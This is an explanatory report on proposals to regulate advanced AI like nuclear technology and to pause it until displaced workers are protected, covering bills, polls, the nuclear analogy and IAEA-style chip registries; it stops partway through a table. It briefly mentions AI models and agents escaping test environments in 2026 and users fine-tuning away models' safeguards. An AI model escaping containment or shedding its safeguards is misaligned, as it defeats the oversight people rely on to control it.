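# Calls to control advanced AI like nuclear weapons and to pause it until displaced workers are protected

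## Who calls for nuclear-style controls on AI, and what they ask for

Supporters of nuclear-style controls on artificial intelligence want governments to restrict the most advanced AI much as they restrict nuclear technology, through bans, licences, control of key materials, inspection and treaties. Scientists, politicians, union leaders and campaigners have argued for versions of this idea for years, and in 2026 members of the US Congress began turning it into bills. There are also calls to halt AI development, or the building of data centres, until workers who lose their jobs to AI have some protection. The same people sometimes make both demands, though the first is about the risk of losing control of a dangerous technology and the second is about workers losing their wages.

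Both demands are aimed mostly at frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train these systems by running enormous amounts of data through a model and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition. Lawmakers find this measure useful because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested what the finished model can do. A law can therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Large amounts of compute also require specialised chips, which some advocates of controls see as AI's equivalent of fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction.

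Calls for nuclear-style controls on AI can refer to two very different regimes. Governments let almost nobody have nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, all but five of the member states promise never to acquire them, and international inspectors use accounting, seals, cameras and site visits, together called nuclear safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Companies may own nuclear reactors and sell the electricity, but only after a regulator approves, which is called licensing. A politician who compares AI to nuclear technology may therefore want either a ban or a system of permits and inspections, and listeners often have to work out which.

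### The calls from 2018 to 2026

Elon Musk made the best-known early comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in March 2018, when he told an audience at the South by Southwest festival in Texas that AI was far more dangerous. He argued that nobody would let just anyone build nuclear warheads, yet no public body supervised AI.

Five years later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter with Musk among its signatories. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and to spend the time on shared safety rules. They also worried about the automation of jobs, but did not make any remedy for it a condition of resuming training. No major laboratory paused. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published its Statement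 on AI Risk, a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, perhaps more readily because it did not commit them to any particular control.

The October 2025 statement, also from the Future of Life Institute, was much firmer. It called for a ban on developing artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most mental tasks. The ban would be lifted only with strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development can proceed safely and controllably. Signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

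The calls grew more numerous in 2026, and several came from people better known for their work on wages than on computing. Robert Reich, US labor secretary under President Bill Clinton, wrote *Stop AI Before it's Too Late* just after the government published poor jobs figures for July. His concerns included lost jobs, slower wage growth, inequality, pollution from data centres, AI companies' campaign money and models that had escaped their test environments. He conceded that it was too early to say what caused the July figures. He was more confident that workers would not get the support they need any time soon, and concluded that the country should stop AI altogether.

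Reich answered the objection that stopping would let foreign competitors get ahead by saying that if the costs exceed the known benefits, China may as well try the technology first. He also disputed the claim that government has no right to stop innovation, arguing that the public already forbids companies to invent new nuclear weapons, pathogens or varieties of cocaine.

That second reply establishes that companies have no general right to build whatever they like, and that a developer who claims one has to explain why AI is special. But it leaves open whether AI should be treated like warheads or like reactors, medicines and aircraft, which are also dangerous and which companies make under supervision. Reich seems to have drawn both conclusions. On 29 September, Reich (2026) repeated the comparison with weapons and pathogens, then argued that government should regulate potentially dangerous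 products and hold companies accountable, and asked, "Why should AI be any different?" This argument supports regulating AI, which is much less restrictive than stopping its development.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a 3 September 2026 announcement from Sanders's office. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, which the office likens to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The law would thus treat superintelligence roughly like a nuclear bomb and less advanced systems more like a reactor.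 Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence the same month as the Sanders announcement.

Representative Ro Khanna of California, whose district lies in Silicon Valley, compares AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. On 10 September Khanna (2026) asked for a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes", and in an interview with the Bucks County Beacon he named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, as one of his models. He said in the same interview that refusing to use AI would be like refusing to use electricity or nuclear technology. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would nevertheless forbid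 recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities, until federal safeguards exist and the new agency approves the activity.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Khanna's model for an AI agency, is itself under pressure from the White House. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* describes a series of executive orders in 2025 that put the commission's rule-making under White House oversight and shortened its licensing timelines. A president who wanted faster approvals could do the same to a similar AI agency.

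The most recent call from organised labour came on 1 December from Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union of educators, health-care professionals and public service workers. *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (Weingarten, 2026) calls for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks, until "meaningful, enforceable and independently verified ..." are in place. It also calls for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Weingarten also praises AI's promise for medicine and schools, and the AFT runs an academy that trains teachers to use it.

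Weingarten complains that developers race ahead with too little regard for workers' economic security. She also warns that a collapse in AI investment could damage members' pensions, a risk the AFT had asked the Treasury to investigate in September. But her pause would end once independent inspectors certified the safeguards, even if no displaced worker had received a payment. Coming from a union president, this suggests how far the fear of losing control of AI had overtaken the fear of losing jobs in this debate by late 2026.

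Some developers support part of what these callers ask for. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging companies to slow frontier development, and other major developers backed him (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). By 30 November Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on capability limits and keep to them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, welcomed Pachocki's proposal but wants governments to turn such limits into a global agreement,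 and finds encouragement in the fact that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That precedent is weaker than it looks because it concerns the use of weapons that states went on building, whereas most callers want to stop people from building the AI at all.

Campaigners have also looked to the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) draws lessons from that movement for organising against AI.

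### What each call would restrict, and what would end it

A pause, called a "moratorium" in bills, is a temporary halt to a stated activity, while a ban has no planned end. For any restriction short of a ban, the condition for lifting it matters as much as the restriction itself.

| Call | What it would restrict | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The passing of at least six months |
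| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| Reich, summer 2026 | AI in general | No condition given |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence | Nothing: the ban is permanent |
| The same bill | Other advanced AI development | A working regulator with rules and a review process |
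| Khanna's planned bill, September 2026 | Self-improving AI | Federal safeguards and the agency's approval |
| Weingarten, December 2026 | Frontier systems with potentially catastrophic risks | Independently verified safeguards |

Most of these calls would end the pause once AI is safe, but "safe" can refer to conditions that are much harder or easier to meet. Congress could set up a regulator and have it publish rules within a few years, if it wanted to. Scientific consensus that superintelligence is controllable might take decades or never come. A voter who supports "a pause until it is safe" could be agreeing to either condition.

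Public consent appears only in the October 2025 statement, whose signatories did not explain how to measure it. Worker protection is even rarer as a condition for ending a pause. The clearest example is the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which makes protection for workers one of the conditions for restarting data-centre construction. Broadband Breakfast's *Silicon Valley Progressive Democrat Calls for ‘New Social Contract’ for AI* (2026) reported in April that even Khanna, a fellow progressive, does not support the act. A separate article from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, calls more broadly for a much shorter working week with no loss of pay and a guaranteed standard of living that covers housing, health care and education.

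Another approach is to make job losses the trigger for a slowdown. Anthropic wrote in a policy framework for the US economy that it would support government rules managing the pace of displacement (the loss of jobs or paid work because AI does the task) if disruption exceeded the economy's ability to adapt. It wants such rules to bind every firm, since a firm that slows down alone loses its market to the others. Under this scheme nothing stops until the damage is already large, which is roughly the reverse of what the moratorium's sponsors want.

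### Who opposes them

President Donald Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage, Ortutay and Sanders reported for the Associated Press in October (*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has long argued that precautionary rules based on speculative harms deprive the country of useful innovation. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, defends new data centres for the investment, construction work and local tax revenue they bring.

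Amodei's objection differs because he accepts much of the alarm. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter, so the group wants AI research paused as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Much of this dispute depends on how long the safety problem will take to solve, which nobody knows.

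Axios noted that some other critics regard talk of apocalypse as advertising for the AI industry and would rather address the harm AI does now. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, accepts that worker displacement is a serious problem but argues in Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* that neither slowing development nor a universal basic income will solve it. She favours overhauling how the country trains workers and moves them between jobs.

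### What the public thinks

Americans want AI to go more slowly. Whether they want it to stop depends a good deal on how the pollster asks.

The most direct poll question about a pause is more than a year old. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 US adults, conducted between 30 July and 4 August 2025. Verasight asked whether they supported or opposed a proposal from "some experts" for a temporary pause, until stronger regulations are in place, on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks. It found 67% in support, 16% opposed and 17% unsure. The question attributed the proposal to experts and mentioned no drawbacks, which may have inflated support, but the poll also predates the escapes and break-ins by AI agents in 2026, which may have raised support since.

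In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such restrictions, reported that just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until safety is proven, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. These figures total more than 100%, so a fair number of people must have supported both, and they may have taken "pause" to mean something like "be careful".

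Polls from 2026 had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, most preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no rules. The AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September about the pace of AI in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it too slow. The margin of error was 2.9 points. The question was about speed, so campaigners who cite the result as support for a pause are overstating it.

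Fear of catastrophe is also common. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Trump's argument about China does not seem to persuade most voters. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026, in which a majority preferred stricter regulation even when told it might mean giving up the American lead.

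The best series on jobs comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), which asked US adults between 22 and 28 June whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the country over the next 20 years. It found that 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in August 2024, and only 5% expected more. People are less worried about their own work. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and found that 41% of those in work were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. In the same survey, 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them.

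About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll also said that protecting American workers was an extremely or very important aim for government AI policy, about the same share as for keeping AI under human control. But none of these questions made one aim a condition of the other, so the figures don't show how many people who want workers protected and AI slowed also want AI halted until workers are protected.

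## How far AI resembles nuclear technology

When Musk or Reich compares AI with nuclear weapons, he is asking his audience to reason from a familiar danger to a new one, which philosophers call an analogical argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), such an argument uses accepted similarities between two things to support the conclusion that they are alike in some further way, and it can make that conclusion more likely without proving it. A textbook chapter, *Arguments VIII*, judges the argument's strength by whether the two things have enough in common, whether the similarities are relevant to the conclusion, and whether a relevant difference has been overlooked.

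*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, found that scholars who compare the two technologies usually point to the scale of the possible harm, the mix of peaceful and military uses, and the strategic advantage at stake. The argument that governments should control AI as they control nuclear technology has four premises: advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, it has both civilian and military uses, rivals are racing to develop it, and building it takes a scarce physical input.

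The danger of AI and the race to build it are reasons to want controls, and its dependence on a scarce input is a reason to expect them to work. Several critics of the analogy agree that AI is dangerous and doubt only that nuclear methods would contain it.

### Catastrophe without a Hiroshima

Since August 1945 the world has known what an atomic bomb does, whereas AI's worst effects are still forecasts, and experts disagree about them. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by Manhattan Project scientists, gathered more than 60 specialists in AI and nuclear risk. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that participants considered the risks of nuclear weapons comparatively well understood, and those of AI uncertain, changing and spread across military and civilian life.

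This disagreement weakens the first premise but does not refute it. A modest chance of an enormous loss can justify expensive precautions, but how much expense is justified depends on how likely the loss is, and the history of the bomb provides no evidence of that likelihood.

Some critics think AI's harms will be of a different kind. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's centre for international security (CISAC), likens AI to nuclear winter, the cascade of disruption that could follow a nuclear war, and points to disinformation, polarisation and the loss of a shared sense of reality. The comparison describes the AI already in use fairly well, but it is less of an answer to people who fear losing control of much more capable systems. A nuclear winter might also kill more people than the explosions.

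AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, which also matters politically. Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero note in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that governments built nuclear controls in response to the destruction of two cities (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024). Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar who wrote a background essay for the Federation of American Scientists' meeting, doubts that AI will ever have such a moment. He adds that even a sudden breakthrough might go unnoticed. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive traces. Yet analysts argued over what had caused them, and President Truman seems to have remained unconvinced for years.

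The absence of an AI disaster makes governments less likely to act, but it does not make the technology any safer. Physicists had good reason to fear an atomic bomb before anyone had built one, and Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their fission research secret. AI in 2026 may have more in common with the years before the bomb than with the years after the war. Even after Hiroshima, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took 23 years, and by then four more countries had tested bombs.

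### A technology with no line between peace and war

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than plutonium, and not a weapon. They point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and that the most important geopolitical use of fission is the bomb, whereas most uses of AI will probably be commercial. They concede that AI might help a country acquire weapons of mass destruction, but argue that having more physics PhDs would too, and nobody regulates advanced degrees as weapons.

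But governments also regulate many things that are not weapons. Horowitz and Kahn suggest the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new drugs before they are sold, as a better model for AI. Requiring developers to get similar approval before releasing an AI model would create a licensing system much like the one Khanna wants. Their objection is therefore an argument against controlling AI like nuclear weapons, but it gives little reason not to license AI like nuclear reactors.

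Klyman and Piliero argue that peaceful and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The United States has used this distinction in energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which get reactor fuel and agree not to enrich. AI has no equivalent step for a developer to give up. A system that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and an inspector can't tell which it will do by looking at the machine.

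Lawmakers can avoid this problem by regulating AI according to its scale or abilities, whatever its purpose, as a compute threshold does. But such a rule also covers harmless and useful systems. A country can have nuclear electricity without doing its own enrichment, but it cannot forgo frontier AI without also giving up the medical research. This is a relevant difference in the textbook's sense, and it means that nuclear-style limits would sacrifice more of the benefits of AI than they did of nuclear technology.

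### A race run by companies

Most scholars in Hatz's review avoid the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI has so many civilian uses, and prefer "technology race". The sums going into AI do look like those of an arms race, however. The Federation of American Scientists puts current spending on AI data centres at over $400 billion, compared with under $50 billion for the Manhattan Project.

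Horowitz and Kahn also think the AI rivalry differs from the nuclear one because AI's value rises gradually with its performance, so a country that comes second still has something worth having. A country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even a crude weapon changes how other countries treat it. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might be an exception because it could give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. This is a large exception, because superintelligence is what Sanders and Casar want to ban.

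An AI race would be a reason to want limits, but it would also make them hard to agree on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. States that were falling behind might hand launch decisions to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which partly automated nuclear retaliation, is a precedent. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) describes AI development as a trap in which each developer gains by pressing on whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone held back. He compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions and judges AI harder to coordinate on most of them, though the scores are his own qualitative judgments.

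Many officials draw the opposite lesson from the same history. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach advanced AI first, and in February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Rebecca Gibbons cites both in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), an essay arguing that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She still wants to create "space and time" for the US government to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

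Gibbons also accepts one part of the analogy. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that might harm millions, though that harm would come later, through users who misuse it. Members of Congress have introduced legislation to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and Gibbons sees similar worries about the power of AI executives. The executives' power is arguably harder to defend because, unlike a president, they are not elected.

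The executives are in this position because private firms build AI. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. Governments therefore have no monopoly on the chips, the talent or the know-how. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting complained that people who talk of a new Manhattan Project overlook this, since Washington cannot manage AI through the central secrecy or direct control it used for the bomb.

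This is a good argument against using the nuclear analogy to justify nationalising AI, but a poor one against licensing it, because private firms run licensed nuclear reactors too. A government can usually make a domestic company obey more easily than it can a rival state. LaRoche and Panda (2026) therefore argue in a podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, that countries should learn to govern AI at home before aiming for international frameworks.

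### A scarce input and a product anyone can copy

Critics of the analogy disagree about whether AI has a counterpart to fissile material. Klyman and Piliero accept that advanced chips are a finite physical input that few countries can make. Horowitz and Kahn reply that chips are already getting past export controls and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

Klyman and Piliero agree, however, that finished models are hard to contain, because a model is a file of numbers. Moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across a border attracts attention, but anyone can download a model once its developer has released it openly. Users can then cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on examples of the behaviour they want. They add that many models just one generation behind the best are openly available.

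Models are easy to copy once they exist, which is a reason to impose controls before training, or at least before release. Most people calling for a pause want this. Horowitz and Kahn would still object that controls on inputs only delay competitors for a limited time. That objection nearly defeats the case for preventing superintelligence permanently, but a limited delay is what Gibbons wants, so that the government has time to act.

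### What the comparison is useful for

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, thinks that critics who list differences between AI and nuclear technology misunderstand how scholars use the comparison. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up the references in what she found. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She left out works that did not examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as AI weapons.

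The 43 works fall into four problem areas.

| Problem area | Nuclear history that scholars study | An example of what they conclude for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a transformative technology | Secrecy about fission and the first plans for international control | Ideas leak even from guarded laboratories, so safety research cannot wait until the last moment |
| International security and strategy | Arms races and deterrence | Closely matched rivals are especially dangerous |
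| International institutions and agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency and arms-control treaties | Copying the agency would probably fail, and hardware is easier to check than software |
| Safety regulation within one country | Reactor licensing, liability law and accident reporting | Developers should show in advance that risks stay below set limits |

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful in three ways even if the technologies are not closely alike. First, it gives scholars a vocabulary. Cold War strategists described how nuclear powers deter each other through mutual assured destruction, and some AI strategists now write of "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states hold back from seizing dominance because rivals could attack their AI infrastructure. Second, it provides warnings. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, so a laboratory that expects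 to keep a breakthrough secret while it works on safety is probably mistaken. Third, scholars can learn something useful even from finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

The last use of the nuclear analogy is to make ambitious proposals respectable. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, and for a few years after the war governments discussed plans, including the Baruch Plan, under which countries would have surrendered dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. Supporters of the analogy reason that if serious people could consider that, their successors can consider an international monopoly over computing power. Perhaps they can, but consideration alone is not enough, and none of the postwar plans took effect.

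Hatz makes a good case for using the analogy in research, but that case gives less support to a politician who argues that governments should ban AI because it is like the bomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between using an analogy to suggest ideas and using it to justify a conclusion, though it notes that the two overlap. Scholars who borrow a concept or a warning are mostly using the analogy to suggest ideas, and can tolerate large differences between the two technologies. Every relevant difference weakens the politician's argument, because it relies on the analogy to justify a ban.

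Her selection also limits what readers can conclude from the number 43. A search for works that draw nuclear lessons for AI will mostly find people who think there are some, and the rule against works with too little nuclear detail probably excluded a fair number of short critical essays. The review is good evidence of how researchers use the analogy, but not of how many accept it. Some choose it partly for convenience. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adopts the nuclear framework in part because AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence, which makes the paper easier to follow but does not make nuclear methods more likely to work.

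Hatz found the most optimism in work on domestic safety regulation, where scholars think AI rules can build on methods regulators have already tried. Confidence in international regulation is lower. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting doubted that anyone could create a full AI counterpart to the nuclear non-proliferation system. The Future of Life Institute helped pay for the meeting, so hostility to strict controls doesn't seem to explain their doubts.

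### Biological weapons as the better comparison

Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, accepts that AI could be catastrophic but thinks campaigners have picked the wrong precedent. In *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One* (2023), she describes the history of nuclear technology as a failure. The public learned of the bomb first, then Chernobyl and Fukushima, and has been wary of nuclear power ever since, although by her figures it is more than 600 times safer than oil. She considers biology a better model. The Cold War powers agreed in the Biological Weapons Convention to give up a class of weapons that were easy to obtain and impossible to control. Strict rules on research followed, and the industry still produced an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 at record speed.

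In several ways, AI resembles biology more closely than it resembles nuclear technology. Biology has an enormous range of peaceful uses, private companies do much of the work, and a dangerous organism, like an AI model, can be copied from a single sample. Klyman and Piliero suggest that AI developers carry out risk assessments like those for research on lethal pathogens.

The Biological Weapons Convention is weakest at checking that others comply, which is what advocates of nuclear-style controls most want. No international agency inspects laboratories or enforces the ban, as Klyman and Piliero acknowledge. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. A treaty on superintelligence with the same gap would give a government little reason to believe that its rivals had stopped developing it.

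The convention also works by purpose, forbidding biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. That suits a technology with many good uses, and it would cover someone who trained a model to design pathogens, but not a company that built superintelligence with good intentions and lost control of it. Policymakers can therefore learn a good deal about preventing misuse from Javorsky's comparison. Preventing loss of control still requires limits on what developers may build and inspectors to check compliance, and nuclear history offers more experience with both.

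### Whether the analogy covers job loss

All the similarities so far concern mass death or the spread of a dangerous capability, which governments built nuclear controls to prevent. Losing a job to AI is a different kind of harm.

Nuclear safeguards are designed to detect forbidden uses, but AI displaces workers when it is used lawfully and as intended. An inspector who found an insurance company using software to handle claims that forty clerks used to handle would have no violation to report. Limits on frontier AI might not protect the clerks' jobs either, since an employer may be able to replace them with a model well below any compute threshold.

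Other technologies are better precedents than nuclear technology for job loss. Panda expects that AI may spread as electricity, aviation and computer networks did, gradually and through thousands of organisations, and he notes that this could still disrupt labour markets severely. Governments did not delay electrification until displaced workers such as lamplighters had new jobs, so these precedents offer no obvious support for pausing AI until workers are protected, though they do not show that doing so would be wrong.

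Nuclear law contains one faint precedent for delaying a technology because of its economic effects. When the U.S. Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, it declared that the effect of civilian atomic energy on social and economic structures "cannot now be determined" and predicted "profound changes in our present way of life". According to the encyclopedia article *Atomic Energy Acts*, Congress wanted ninety days to review the economic and safety implications of equipment that used fissionable material before the Atomic Energy Commission licensed it. The delay was short, and Congress only had to study the effects, not compensate anyone for them.

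Dasdan offers a stronger link between the two demands, one that does not involve nuclear weapons. In his simplified model of an industry, productivity rises and each firm chooses between producing more and shortening its workers' hours. Under certain conditions every firm produces more, although firms and workers would all have been better off if every firm had shortened hours. He sees the same problem in AI development, where nobody wants to slow down alone. If he is right, protecting workers and slowing AI both need rules that bind every firm. However, he has worked this out only for working hours and conjectures that it extends to wages and job security. Even if it does, the rule firms need might be one on hours or pay, which they could follow while still developing AI.

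Reich's point about the public's right to forbid inventions also applies to AI, since a legislature that may ban a technology may also allow it on the condition that workers are protected. But the legislature would still need a reason to impose that condition, perhaps a belief that companies owe something to the people whose work they replace, or a suspicion that those people will have no bargaining power left once the replacement is complete.

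## Controlling computing chips as nuclear material is controlled

A law against training very large AI models does little unless someone can detect violations. Most plans for detecting them start with the chips that training requires and borrow heavily from the methods inspectors use to track uranium and plutonium.

### How inspectors keep track of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, is responsible for nuclear safeguards. A state must tell the agency about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one, and must describe the layout and the expected flow of material before any uranium or plutonium arrives. Inspectors use this description to choose where to measure what enters and leaves, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary. Mines are mostly exempt because the full procedures start only when uranium is pure enough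 to enrich or make into fuel.

The next step is accounting, in which the operator records every receipt and shipment and inspectors compare the books with their own measurements. In plants that handle powders and liquids, the two rarely match exactly, and a state could hide a theft in the difference. It could also exaggerate how much it threw away, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant during an inspection. Seals and cameras make these tricks harder, because inspectors can see on their next visit whether anyone has opened a container or moved its contents.

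Inspectors also need to know how much material must be missing before it matters. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium.

How often inspectors should visit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for the plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Its goal is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month (IAEA, 2025), so a state that started with metal might finish the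 parts before anyone noticed.

Experts dispute the quantities too. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the figure is often wrongly described as the smallest amount that would make a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues for cutting the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their current levels. The nuclear threshold is therefore partly a budget compromise, which is relevant to critics' complaint that AI thresholds are arbitrary.

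Accounting covers only the material a state has declared. After the IAEA discovered secret nuclear work in some states, it drew up the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, under which states give inspectors more information and access so they can also look for undeclared material. In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, and applied safeguards in 190 states. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) acknowledges that the agency's workload is growing while its budget stays tight.

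All of this depends on the state letting inspectors in. The IAEA (2026) told Iran in January that it would need declarations and access to the nuclear sites damaged in military attacks before it could conclude that nobody had diverted the material. By June it still had not reached a conclusion for 2025 about a stock that included 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Even at 20% enrichment, the minimum for highly enriched uranium, those 440 kilograms would contain 88 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than three significant quantities.

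### The same steps applied to chips

Researchers have been adapting these rules to AI for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much fuller draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe. It proposes a halt, led by the United States and China, that might last decades.

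The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Its suggested ending conditions mostly concern safety research and controls on misuse, but Scher and colleagues add that world leaders might also want a remedy for unemployment first. They admit that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement.

A chip registry would serve as the counterpart of the nuclear declaration. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists. The registry would list the chips' location, number, type and serial numbers, and how they connect to one another. States would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.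 They would also keep counting broken chips until inspectors had certified their destruction, since an owner might otherwise report a chip as scrap and repair it later.

Owners could keep their registered chips, but only in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. A large data centre could stay where it is, but a university with 50 chips in a basement would probably have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely, as many people already do with rented computing power.

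*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes building up to such controls more gradually. Its plan would start with a registry and a unique identifier for each advanced chip, and later add random audits and a record of who has held each chip. States could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified their rules on frontier AI.

The AI counterpart of the significant quantity is the compute threshold. The draft has three.

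| Training | Rule under the draft agreement |
|---|---|
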